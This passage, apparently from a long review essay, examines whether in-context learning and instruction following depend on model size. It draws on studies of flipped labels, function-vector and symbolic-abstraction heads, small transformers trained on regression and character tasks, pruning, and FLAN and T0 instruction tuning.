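The two research groups also disagree about GPT-3. Pan and colleagues found that, with 16 examples, the 175-billion-parameter model did as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary ones. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks the same model lost more accuracy from unrelated labels than any smaller GPT-3 model did. The two studies used different datasets, prompts and labels (numbers in one, "foo" and "bar" in the other). Pan and colleagues found that numbers and letters worked consistently better than symbols such as "@", perhaps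 because they are more common in training text. If such details can determine whether a model seems able to learn a new mapping, no single experiment can establish the size at which task learning begins.

### Why larger models respond more to the examples

One explanation is that larger models take more features of the examples into account. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, worked this out for a simplified attention layer that predicts a number from *M* noisy examples. The inputs vary in many directions, some more than others. A layer of size *r* can use only the *r* directions with the most variation, so a larger layer uses more of the input. After long pretraining, the average squared error is approximately

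*missed signal + (1/M) × [(r + 1) × used signal + r × missed signal + r × label noise]*

Here the used signal is the part of the true rule that lies in the *r* directions the layer can use, and the missed signal is the rest. A larger layer misses less of the rule but also takes in more noise. Suppose there are 16 examples and the total signal is 1. A small layer with *r* = 2 can use 0.2 of it, and a large layer with *r* = 10 can use all of it. The formula gives these errors:

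| Label noise | Small layer, *r* = 2 | Large layer, *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.31 |

The large layer is better with clean labels and worse with noisy ones. With noisy labels, its error is above 1, which is the error it would have if it ignored the examples and always predicted zero.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They tested Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters on five classification tasks, giving 16 examples for each task and reversing a growing share of the labels. Larger models started with higher accuracy but lost more of it as more labels were reversed, in both base and chat versions. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each review, the 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both the review and the added sentence.

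The theory explains why inconsistent labels hurt larger models more, but not why larger models are better at following labels that are all reversed. Such labels contain no noise, since they follow the opposite rule perfectly. The simplified layer's prediction is proportional to the labels, so reversing every label reverses the prediction whatever the layer's size. A small layer would therefore follow reversed labels as readily as ordinary ones. The theory leaves out the model's prior knowledge that praise goes with "positive", which the reversed examples have to overcome. It also predicts no threshold, because the error changes in regular steps as *r* increases.

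### Evidence from other models

Studies of newer models agree that size matters but disagree on whether small models are capable of task learning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning (2025)* says that examples can't easily replace the ordinary meaning of labels in small models, and cites earlier work in which even hundreds of examples often failed to do so. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers (2025)* reports that every model it tested, including models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, could learn from changed labels on tasks about understanding a given text. In one task, the examples labelled hateful posts "non-hate", and the researchers scored the models against the changed labels.

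The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The small models counted as learning because their scores improved as they saw more examples. A model can improve in this way and still give the ordinary label most of the time, so it would fail the stricter test that Jerry Wei and colleagues used. Models that rely on self-attention, the mechanism in ordinary transformers, gained the most from additional examples, so design matters as well as size.

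Breslow and colleagues' bit-string experiment also measures task learning, because random digits have no meaning that could reveal the rule. The gradual gains across the Qwen3 models are therefore the best evidence so far about how task learning grows with model size within one recent family.

Larger models may be better at ICL partly because they combine task recognition and task learning more effectively. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that these two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with stronger competition do worse at ICL overall. They also adaptively combined the predictions of two small models, and the combination outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

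### Function-vector heads

The attention heads that matter most for few-shot accuracy are mostly not induction heads. In the experiments described earlier, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads. These heads produce a compact internal code for the task that the examples demonstrate. Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word. Researchers identify such a head as follows:

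1. They run the model on many prompts that demonstrate opposites and average the head's output.
2. They shuffle the answers in a new prompt, so that its ten examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. They replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1 and measure how much more strongly the model now predicts the correct opposite.

If the prediction improves a lot, the head's output must carry information about the task. Adding the combined output of the strongest such heads to a shuffled prompt restored most of the lost accuracy in nearly all the models Yin and Steinhardt tested.

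To find out which heads a model needs, Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of selected heads with averages taken over many tasks, which removes any information specific to the current prompt. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads reduced accuracy, but removing function-vector heads reduced it more. The two groups are hard to separate because, although few heads are in the top 2 percent on both measures, a typical function-vector head scores higher as an induction head than 90 to 95 percent of all heads. They therefore repeated the test, keeping the strongest function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and keeping the strongest induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing heads at random, while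 removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially.

The difference widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two groups mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. But the strength of function-vector heads showed no clear trend with size, so the widening difference is weaker evidence that a new mechanism for ICL takes over in larger models. Their strength was very low in the 70-million-parameter model, perhaps because that model is too small, but it was also very low in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It was highest in the models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may depend more on the size of each head than on the size of the model.

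Function-vector heads formed later in training than induction heads in all seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. The function-vector heads' scores then rose gradually until the end of training. Many of these heads began as induction heads and lost that behaviour, but no head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy started to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising, so induction heads may help function-vector heads to develop.

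Function-vector heads develop gradually, and at about the same training step in models of different sizes, though eight snapshots per model give only a rough date. Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing of induction heads also hardly depends on size. Neither kind of head therefore shows the size-dependent jump that would support the relocation objection. Step 16,000 corresponds to about 34 billion training tokens, roughly a ninth of what every GPT-3 model saw.

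Function-vector heads also shouldn't be equated with task learning. Models learn to give opposites during pretraining, so a code for "give the opposite" may only identify a familiar task. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning (2025)* reports separate heads for recognizing a task and learning one. Task-recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, while task-learning heads attend more to the question the model has to answer. Several of the strongest induction heads also rank high for task recognition, which would explain why removing them can seriously hurt performance.

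### A circuit for abstract rules

Function-vector heads can also take part in applying a rule to entirely arbitrary words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, sequences like this:

```
kite ^ lamp ^ kite
drum ^ salt ^ drum
fern ^ coin ^
```

The rule is ABA, in which the third word repeats the first, so the answer is "fern". Under the other rule, ABB, the third word repeats the second and the answer would be "coin". The model got 95 percent of such problems right after two examples. Because the words were random, it could not have used associations between them. Yang and colleagues found that three groups of heads do most of the work:

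1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the words within each example. At the second "kite", they find the first "kite" and pass on its position, so the model represents this word as an instance of A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, find the pattern in these variables. Both completed examples end in A, so the heads predict that the last line will too.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, look up which word in the last line is A and produce "fern".

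To test this account, Yang and colleagues made pairs of prompts in which the same word played role A in one and role B in the other. When they copied a head's output from one prompt into the other, the answer tended to change as the account predicts. Removing the strongest heads in any one group quickly drove the probability of the correct answer to zero, but they had to remove nearly all the other heads in the same layers to get the same result. The symbolic heads don't separate variables from words perfectly, since they keep some information about the particular words.

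Across all heads, symbolic induction scores correlate at 0.82 with function-vector scores, but at only 0.13 with ordinary induction scores. The function-vector heads therefore seem to work out the rule in this task. Symbolic induction heads and induction heads are almost entirely different, despite their similar names.

A later version of the research covered 13 models from four families. The circuit appeared in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters. In GPT-2 models, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was low and symbol abstraction heads rarely appeared. An objector could cite the circuit as a mechanism for reasoning in context that large models have and small ones lack.

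But every GPT-2 model is smaller than every model in the other families, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of family. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the others from 2024, and GPT-2 was trained on far less text. If size alone were responsible, the circuit would have to appear between 1.5 and about 2 billion parameters, which is a suspiciously narrow range. A fair test would be to train a small model on modern data, or to compare small and large models from one family in which only the large ones have the circuit.

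*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) tested part of this. Li and Webb trained models with the smallest GPT-2 design, around 90 million parameters, from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. The models formed symbol abstraction heads if their training data were varied enough. To check for the mechanism, Li and Webb changed the internal representation of the third word from its average state under one rule to its average state under the other. The table shows how often this switched the model's answer to the one required by the other rule.

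| What varied | Less diverse data | Switched | More diverse data | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training sequences | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Different words | 100 | 5% | 500 | nearly 100% |
| Rules, with 100 different words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that always play the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

With only 200 training sequences, the models didn't learn to solve new problems. The other results are more informative, because even the models trained on less diverse data solved new problems of the kind they had seen, but without the symbolic mechanism. Models trained with few different words developed that mechanism if training continued long after they reached high accuracy. A network of about 17 million parameters without attention responded to the intervention in the same way, though how it implements the rule is unknown.

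So GPT-2's size doesn't prevent a network from forming symbol abstraction heads. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models (2025)* also reports that a model with only two layers can learn abstract patterns of this kind. But a network that trains on nothing else can devote all its parameters to the task, whereas GPT-2 had to learn English as well. Li and Webb's models also didn't form symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, they applied the rule by rearranging the representations of the two words in the last example. The full three-stage circuit may therefore need a larger model, more varied rules, or both.

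Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced the same three stages in three model families as the number of examples increased. The circuit was already working before the models reached high accuracy, and the contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Copying internal activity from prompts with more examples into a prompt with none raised accuracy from 1 to 56 percent. On this evidence, examples activate a circuit that pretraining has already built, though the model still needs them to identify whether the rule is ABA or ABB.

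### Which kind of in-context learning the objection needs

These results strengthen premise 2 of the relocation objection if the premise is only that task learning improves with model size. This improvement appears in several model families, and Pan and colleagues found it in base models of known size. The results don't show that task learning appears unpredictably at some size. The apparent thresholds vary with the task, the labels and the model family, and the sharpest ones come from models of unknown size or from PaLM, which has three widely spaced sizes. The findings on internal mechanisms don't establish a threshold either.

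If premise 2 is restricted to task learning, then premise 1, that ICL explains the emergent abilities, has to be about task learning too. But a model given five solved bookshelf puzzles is doing something closer to task recognition, since five puzzles are too few to teach it deduction. The objection fails if "in-context learning" means task recognition in premise 1 and task learning in premise 2.

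That doesn't support the reduction claim. If small models recognise tasks nearly as well as large ones, task recognition can't explain why only the large ones solve the puzzles. The difference would have to come from what the models can do after recognising the task, such as drawing the deductions, and the reduction claim was supposed to make that kind of ability unnecessary.

The objection is stronger for tasks whose rule the model can learn only from the examples, such as the bit strings or the ABA sequences, because both premises are then about task learning. Anyone who attributes a large model's success on such a task to in-context learning still has to explain why larger models are better at learning the rule.

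## In-context learning in small models

Some transformers with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn new rules from examples in their prompts. Researchers train these models from scratch on artificial tasks, and whether in-context learning (ICL) appears depends mainly on what the training data contain and how training proceeds. This evidence is the main factual reply to the relocation objection, but it is incomplete because each of these models learns only a narrow kind of task, and small models trained on ordinary language benefit much less from examples.

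### Linear regression from examples

A simple kind of rule multiplies each number in a list by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose each list has two numbers, and the prompt contains two examples and a query:

```
(1, 2) → 1
(2, 1) → 5
(4, 1) →
```

The first example alone doesn't determine the rule. Coefficients of 1 and 0 fit it, and so do 3 and −1, but they give different answers to the query, 4 and 11. Only 3 and −1 also fit the second example, so the answer is 11. Statisticians call finding coefficients from examples in this way linear regression.

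Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters to do this with lists of 20 numbers. The smallest GPT-3 model is about 13 times as large. Training went as follows:

1. A program picked 20 random coefficients.
2. It generated random lists and used the coefficients to compute an output for each.
3. The model read the lists and outputs in order, predicting each output from the pairs before it.
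4. The training program adjusted the model's weights to reduce the squared error, then started again with new coefficients.

The model saw about 32 million sets of coefficients during training. Garg and colleagues then tested it on new sets without changing its weights. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best method for this problem, finds all 20 coefficients exactly from 20 examples, and the model performed comparably to it regardless of the number of examples.

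Memorisation can't explain this. If the model had remembered all 32 million sets and used the one closest to the new rule, its error would have been about 0.2. It did nearly as well when trained on only 10,000 sets, the closest of which would have given an error of about 0.5. Another model of the same design learned decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. After 100 examples its error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a common method for learning such trees.

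When Garg and colleagues multiplied the numbers in the lists by three, the regression model's error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Smaller models, with 0.2 and 1.2 million parameters, also had larger errors than the one with 9.5 million.

The order of the training problems could matter even more. With lists of 50 numbers, the loss barely fell during 500,000 steps of ordinary training. When the problems started easy and gradually got harder, the loss came close to the best possible in the same number of steps. Someone who saw only the first run might have concluded that the model was too small.

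### How many tasks a model needs to see

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited the number of different rules in the training data. Each rule had eight coefficients, and the outputs contained random noise. A model could do well in training by using either of two strategies.

One strategy is to memorise the training rules and work out which of them the examples fit. The best way to do this is to average the rules, giving each a weight proportional to

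*e^(−S / 2σ²)*

where *S* is the sum of the rule's squared errors on the examples and *σ²* is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. If two remembered rules have errors of 0.5 and 2.5, their weights are proportional to *e*⁻¹ and *e*⁻⁵, so the first gets about 98 percent. This works very well for rules on the list and badly for others. The alternative is ridge regression, which fits coefficients to the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero to allow for noise. It works for any rule, but on the training rules it is less accurate than memorisation.

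Memorisation therefore gives the lowest training loss. With up to about 64 rules, an eight-layer transformer behaved as if it had memorised them and did poorly on new ones. With more rules, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained on more sequences without adding rules. The extra training pushed the model back towards memorisation when the number of rules was below a threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and made it better at learning new rules when the number was above it.

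A smaller, four-layer model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. Making this model deeper or wider raised its threshold, while widening the eight-layer model had no effect. So a larger model can need more varied data before it learns new rules from examples, perhaps because it has more room to memorise. One would expect the opposite if size were the main requirement for ICL.

The threshold also roughly doubled each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of coefficients. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a similar transition mathematically for a simplified attention layer. In their theory, the number of rules must grow in proportion to the number of coefficients, and the number of training sequences must grow with the square of the number of coefficients.

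One could object that this is still emergence with scale, because larger collections of text contain more kinds of task. That variety may be why language models acquire ICL at all, and Raventós and colleagues conclude that a dataset has to be both large and diverse. But diversity can't explain differences between models trained on the same text, such as the Qwen3 models in the bit-string experiment. Also, no one knows how to count the tasks in ordinary text, so we can't yet use the regression threshold to work out how much text a language model needs.

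### Recurring and rare items

Ordinary text isn't neatly arranged into examples, so it is less obvious why a language model would learn ICL from it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for an explanation in how often items recur. They trained a 12-layer transformer on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence contained eight characters with their labels, then a final character for the model to label.

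A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the model could store the labels in its weights and ignore the examples. To test for ICL, Chan and colleagues used two characters the model had never seen, labelled them 0 and 1 at random, and gave four examples of each. They found that several properties of the training data encouraged ICL:

- **Burstiness.** In a bursty sequence, the final character had already appeared three times. Names in a news story are bursty in this sense, being rare in general but frequent within one text. The more sequences were bursty, the better the model became at ICL.
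- **Many rare classes.** ICL improved as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800. With more characters, each one appeared less often and was harder to memorise.
- **Changing meanings.** ICL also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, as a word can have several meanings.

Burstiness and a large number of classes were necessary for in-context learning. The transformer stayed the same size throughout, so the data alone determined whether it acquired the ability. Architecture mattered too, since recurrent networks with the same number of parameters never did better than chance.

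Most of these models either used the examples or remembered the labels, but not both. Language models do both, and a skewed distribution of classes made this possible. Chan and colleagues set the frequency of each class in proportion to

*1 / rank^α*

With α = 0, all classes are equally common, and the model acquired ICL but didn't memorise labels. With α = 1, the tenth most common class appears a tenth as often as the most common one. The model then memorised the common characters and still used examples for new ones. Higher values of α weakened ICL. The right amount of skew therefore lets ICL coexist with memorisation, though skew doesn't promote ICL in itself. Word frequencies in natural languages have an α of about 1.

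Reddy reproduced these effects in the two-layer attention network described earlier and explained them as a race between memorisation and ICL. Having many rare classes slows memorisation, and burstiness speeds up ICL. Once either one has brought the loss close to zero, little error remains to train the other.

### In-context learning that fades

ICL can also disappear during training. Some of Chan and colleagues' models used the examples at first, then came to rely on remembered labels. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) report in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that earlier work had shown that this sometimes happens after long training. They found that ICL is replaced by a hybrid strategy that combines information from the weights and the context.

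The two strategies compete, but they also share parts of their circuits. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, ICL couldn't form quickly by itself and appeared only because the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. This finding helped them find a training setup in which ICL appears and persists.

The regression experiments were similar. When Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller model on up to about 1,000 rules, its predictions on new rules first approached those of ridge regression and later moved away. The number of training steps before this reversal grew with the number of rules to the power 0.47, so doubling the rules delayed it by about 39 percent. With more rules than that, the predictions kept improving throughout a run of 2 million steps.

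Longer training means more data and more compute, so in these experiments ICL first grows with scale and then shrinks. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that ICL simply emerges with scale. However, the fading may be confined to models trained repeatedly on a narrow set of items. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy kept rising in the Pythia language models.

### Small models of simple English

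Small language models might do better if the language were simpler. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) filtered a large collection of text to keep passages made up almost entirely of about 21,000 words found in speech to children. They trained models with 1 to 165 million parameters on these passages and simplified the test questions in the same way.

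Without examples, their 165-million-parameter model averaged 64 percent on eight simplified tasks, slightly better than the 62 percent of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. This lead depends on textual entailment, where the small model scored 79 percent and Pythia 50. On the other seven tasks, Pythia was ahead by about 2 points. Still, the small model came that close with a sixth of the parameters, so most of the gap between small and large models may come from the difficulty of the language.

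Muckatira and colleagues describe this as ICL, but they use the term for tests without examples too. When they added examples, on seven of the tasks, the small model got worse:

| Examples in the prompt | 165M model, simple English | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 59% |
| 1 | 56% | 57% |
| 2 | 56% | 57% |
| 3 | 54% | 58% |
| 4 | 54% | 60% |

They conclude that few-shot learning needs larger models, which favours the objector. The evidence for this is weak, because examples also barely helped Pythia, a model six times the size. The filter may also have made ICL harder to learn by cutting the text into fragments, some as short as 32 tokens, which left the model little earlier text to learn from. But the experiment does show that simplifying the language was not enough to give a small model few-shot learning.

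### Removing parts of large models

Another approach is to remove parts of a large model. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) set growing shares of the weights to zero in four models with between 13 and 33 billion parameters. The table shows what share they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | Weights removed |
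|---|---|
| Recall facts (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Recall facts (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Answer from a passage in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Answer from a passage that contradicts known facts | 70% |
| Learn a linear rule from 32 examples | 60% |
| Learn a rule given by a small neural network | 60% |
| Learn a decision tree | 70% |

The last three tasks used lists of random numbers, so general knowledge was little help. Jin and colleagues got a similar result when they made the linear task harder. They suggest that a model needs more parameters for each additional fact it stores but can use one procedure to learn many rules.

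A pruned model differs from a small model trained from scratch, because a large network may be easier to train even if most of its weights later prove unnecessary. Jin and colleagues therefore also compared separately trained OPT models of different sizes. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters noticeably reduced recall of facts, but a 6.7-billion-parameter model could still answer questions from a passage almost as well as the 30-billion one. Learning from examples was similarly robust. This is good evidence that ICL depends less on size than factual memory does, but it is only weak evidence about models below a few billion parameters, where any threshold might lie.

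Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, ranked the 4,608 attention heads of OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model, by importance for 14 language tasks and removed the least important first. They could remove about 70 percent of the heads, with 15.7 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy, whether or not the prompt contained examples. But when the prompt contained examples, accuracy fell sharply once they removed more than about 10 percent of the feed-forward (MLP) layers.

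The stripped-down model was still large, with about 50 billion parameters. Bansal and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than the few-shot gain, and a model can keep its accuracy on a familiar task without learning much from the examples. They suggest that large language models may be undertrained for ICL, in which case better training could achieve more with the same number of parameters.

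### Losing in-context learning at a fixed size

The Basque experiment shows that a model can lose ICL without losing any parameters. When Elhady and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Basque alone, its score on Copain, their test of ICL, fell almost to zero within the first few steps and then partly recovered. When 20 percent of the training text was English, the model kept nearly all of its original score.

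Without English, the weights moved further in the first ten steps than they did in the entire run with English, which suggests that the sudden change of language caused the damage. To test this, Elhady and colleagues tried other ways of softening the change: using English only in the first tenth of training, repeatedly averaging the weights with earlier values, or using LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change. The table gives final scores, including accuracy on Basque exam and reading questions, where guessing would score about 26 percent.

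| Further training | Copain | Basque questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 27.4% |
| Basque and English | 43.4% | 34.1% |
| Basque only | 20.1% | 28.9% |
| English in the first tenth only | 42.9% | 35.1% |
| Basque only, with averaged weights | 42.7% | 34.9% |
| Basque only, with LoRA | 39.6% | 28.0% |

These results fit the reduction claim fairly well. The model that lost much of its ICL hardly improved on the Basque questions, although it had learned to predict Basque text. The LoRA model kept most of its ICL but also failed to improve on the questions. Success seems to have required both ICL and enough knowledge of the language, which is the combination the reduction claim describes.

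However, the Basque questions came with worked examples, so a model that had lost ICL would have trouble with them even if it had learned the answers. The link was also weaker in Indonesian, where the model trained with English scored only 30.8 percent on Copain, about what picking listed items at random would give, yet still improved by 4 points on Indonesian exam questions. Training with English preserved ICL much less in Arabic and Indonesian than in Basque.

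The experiment shows that 7 billion parameters are not sufficient for ICL. They could still be necessary, since the experiment included no small models. The result is a bigger problem for the relocation objection if the objection is based on loss instead of size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) defines an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Under this definition, a small model with a low enough loss could also have emergent abilities.

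But loss on Basque text didn't determine ICL. When Elhady and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the model trained only on Basque predicted Basque slightly better than the model trained on both Basque and English, but it scored 29.4 percent on Copain, compared with 47.8 percent for the other model. Training a finished model on a new language is unusual, so loss may still be a good guide to ICL in ordinary pretraining.

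### Is this the same kind of in-context learning?

The objector's best answer is that regression and character labelling are not the kind of ICL that matters. GPT-3 can use examples of translation, arithmetic or word puzzles without being trained specifically to do so. Garg and colleagues trained their model only on regression problems, in exactly the form used to test it. They leave open how far large language models learn from examples in the way their model does.

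Part of this answer fails because small models can acquire ICL even when training doesn't require it. Chan and colleagues' transformer could have memorised its labels, and Raventós and colleagues' could have achieved a lower training loss by memorising its rules, but both learned to use examples anyway.

The point about generality is stronger. A model that can learn any linear rule can't learn to unscramble a word, and none of these experiments produced a small model that could do both. Large models may be necessary for learning many different kinds of rule, which would fit the evidence that task learning improves with size in models trained on web text. But models could gain the ability to learn these kinds of rule one at a time as size increases. General ICL would then improve gradually, consistent with the weak form of the objection, rather than appear suddenly at a particular size.

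Even in larger models, training and design can matter more than size. The 7-billion-parameter DNA model Evo2 did better on Breslow and colleagues' bit strings than a Qwen3 language model twice its size.

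## How large a model must be to follow instructions

The relocation objection also applies to instruction following, where it has a more direct starting point than it does for in-context learning (ICL). In 2021, researchers at Google found that instruction tuning helped very large models and harmed smaller ones. Other researchers soon found that it could help models hundreds of times smaller, so the threshold was specific to one way of training. Larger models still follow instructions better, especially unfamiliar instructions.

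### The threshold in the first FLAN study

To see how the benefit of instruction tuning depended on size, Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, the last being the size of FLAN. They trained each on about 40 tasks and tested it on three types of task left out of the training: deciding whether one sentence implies another, answering factual questions from memory, and common-sense reasoning. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models on these unseen tasks but made the three smaller ones worse.

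As a possible explanation, Wei and colleagues suggested that learning 40 tasks might use all of a small model's capacity and leave it worse at everything else, while a large model would have room to learn the tasks and also how to follow instructions in general. Google's *Introducing FLAN* (2021), which announced the work, described model scale as "very important for the ability of the model to benefit from instruction tuning".

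In their 2022 paper on emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues list instruction following as emerging at 68 billion parameters and 1.3 × 10²³ training operations. But they note that another group had since produced the same behaviour in smaller models of a different design, and they warn that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed.

Even within the FLAN series, the threshold is hard to place. The series had no model between 8 and 68 billion parameters, a gap of about three doublings. The models probably also differed in how much text they were trained on. Wei and colleagues put the training compute of the 8-billion model at 7 × 10²¹ operations. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, that implies about 150 billion training tokens, compared with about 320 billion for the 68-billion model.

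### Smaller models that gained from tuning

The other group was BigScience, an open research project. Its paper *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) described T0, which has 11 billion parameters, and a version with 3 billion. Both started from Google's T5 models. The training prompts came from a public collection by 36 contributors, whom the researchers encouraged to vary their wording. For example, one prompt for recognising paraphrases is written as if an administrator of the website Quora were asking whether two posts have the same meaning and can be merged.

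Sanh and colleagues left four types of task out of training and tested the models on 11 datasets of those types, without examples in the prompt. The table gives seven of the results, in percent. Each is the median over several wordings of the instruction.

| Task | Guessing | T5 11B, untuned | T0 3B | T0 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the ending of a story (StoryCloze) | 50 | 49 | 85 | 95 |
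| Choose a likely cause or effect (COPA) | 50 | 55 | 75 | 91 |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 50 | 52 | 64 | 81 |
| Does one text imply another? (CB) | 33 | 34 | 50 | 79 |
| The same, with deliberately hard texts (ANLI, round 1) | 33 | 33 | 34 | 45 |
| Does a word have the same meaning twice? (WiC) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 57 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? (Winogrande) | 50 | 51 | 51 | 60 |

The 3-billion model clearly beat the untuned 11-billion model on five of the 11 datasets, although it is smaller than the 8-billion model that FLAN's training harmed. On the other six, it stayed at or near the guessing rate, while the tuned 11-billion model scored 6 to 11 points higher. Someone who tested only those six would have concluded that instruction tuning starts to work somewhere between 3 and 11 billion parameters. The apparent threshold therefore depends on the task, as it does for task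 learning.

Size alone did not enable a model to use instructions either. When Sanh and colleagues gave the largest base GPT-3 model ten wordings of the RTE task, it scored roughly at chance on nine of them. Its median score was 53 percent, while T0, with a sixteenth of the parameters, had a median of 81 percent. Instructions can also lower accuracy. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the ending of a passage, T0 scored 34 percent with instructions and 58 percent without them.

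Google followed with Flan-T5, also built on T5 and trained on 1,836 tasks. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists its five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning had benefited models from 77 million to 540 billion parameters, with larger models performing better. Better training could also outweigh a large difference in size. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 50.3 percent on the MMLU exam questions without examples, while OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, scored 49.1 percent.

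### Why the threshold moved

Sanh and colleagues point out that T0, with 11 billion parameters, is not much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model that FLAN's training made worse. They suggest the results were opposite because T5 has a different design and was pretrained to fill gaps in text, a method they regard as more effective, and because their prompts varied more in length and style than FLAN's.

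The amount of pretraining may be another reason. T5 was pretrained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, roughly seven times what the compute figure implies for the 8-billion-parameter FLAN model. Wei and colleagues list the 11-billion T5 at 3.3 × 10²² operations. If the smaller T5 models were trained on the same amount of text, the 3-billion one used about 9 × 10²¹, slightly more than the 8-billion FLAN model. The 3-billion T0 therefore lowered the threshold in parameters but not clearly in compute. The 250-million Flan-T5 lowered both, since by the same estimate its base model used less than 10²¹ operations.

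T5's design isn't essential for smaller models to benefit from instruction tuning. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports that tuning brought large average benefits to LLaMA models, which have the same general design as FLAN and GPT-3, at every size from 7 billion parameters up. The smallest models had the greatest relative improvement, while the 65-billion-parameter base model matched or beat its tuned version on three benchmarks. FLAN showed the reverse pattern, although its benchmarks and training data were different.

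Longpre and colleagues' results also count against the idea that 40 tasks use up a small model's capacity. They tuned T5 models of five sizes on sets of 8 to more than 1,800 tasks. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, scores kept rising as they added tasks for all but the smallest model, which peaked before the full set. If a model with 250 million parameters can still improve after 800 tasks, 40 tasks are unlikely to have used up the capacity of one with 8 billion. Capacity does seem to have a milder effect. On tasks that were part of the training, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, and the decline was smaller in larger models.

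The training data mattered too. When Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on the original FLAN collection, it scored 41.4 percent on MMLU without examples, about 9 points less than with the newer collection. That is still far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the old data probably don't fully explain why FLAN failed at small sizes. No single experiment has changed FLAN's design, pretraining and data one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

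### Practice on tasks and the use of instructions

Instruction tuning can improve a model even if the model makes little use of the instructions, because the training also gives it practice on many tasks. For the 137-billion-parameter FLAN model, however, that practice was not enough without the instructions.

In very small models, the instructions seem to contribute much less. Albalak, Shrivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU*, studied models with fewer than 500 million parameters. When the models were tested without examples, training on many tasks gave an average relative improvement of 31 percent, and training on tasks from the same domain as the test added another 37.6 percent. Instruction tuning added only about 2 percent. This is better evidence for the objector than FLAN's threshold, because it concerns the instructions themselves. However, the large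 and small models came from different studies with different tasks, so the contrast may not be due to size alone.

*CLASS-IT* (2025) describes a similar result in small models trained on about as much language as a child encounters. Instruction tuning helped somewhat when the models were trained further on a specific task, but the benefit was less clear without that training. The tests without further training mostly measured grammar and factual knowledge, though, so they could have missed an improvement in following requests.

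### Small models in 2026

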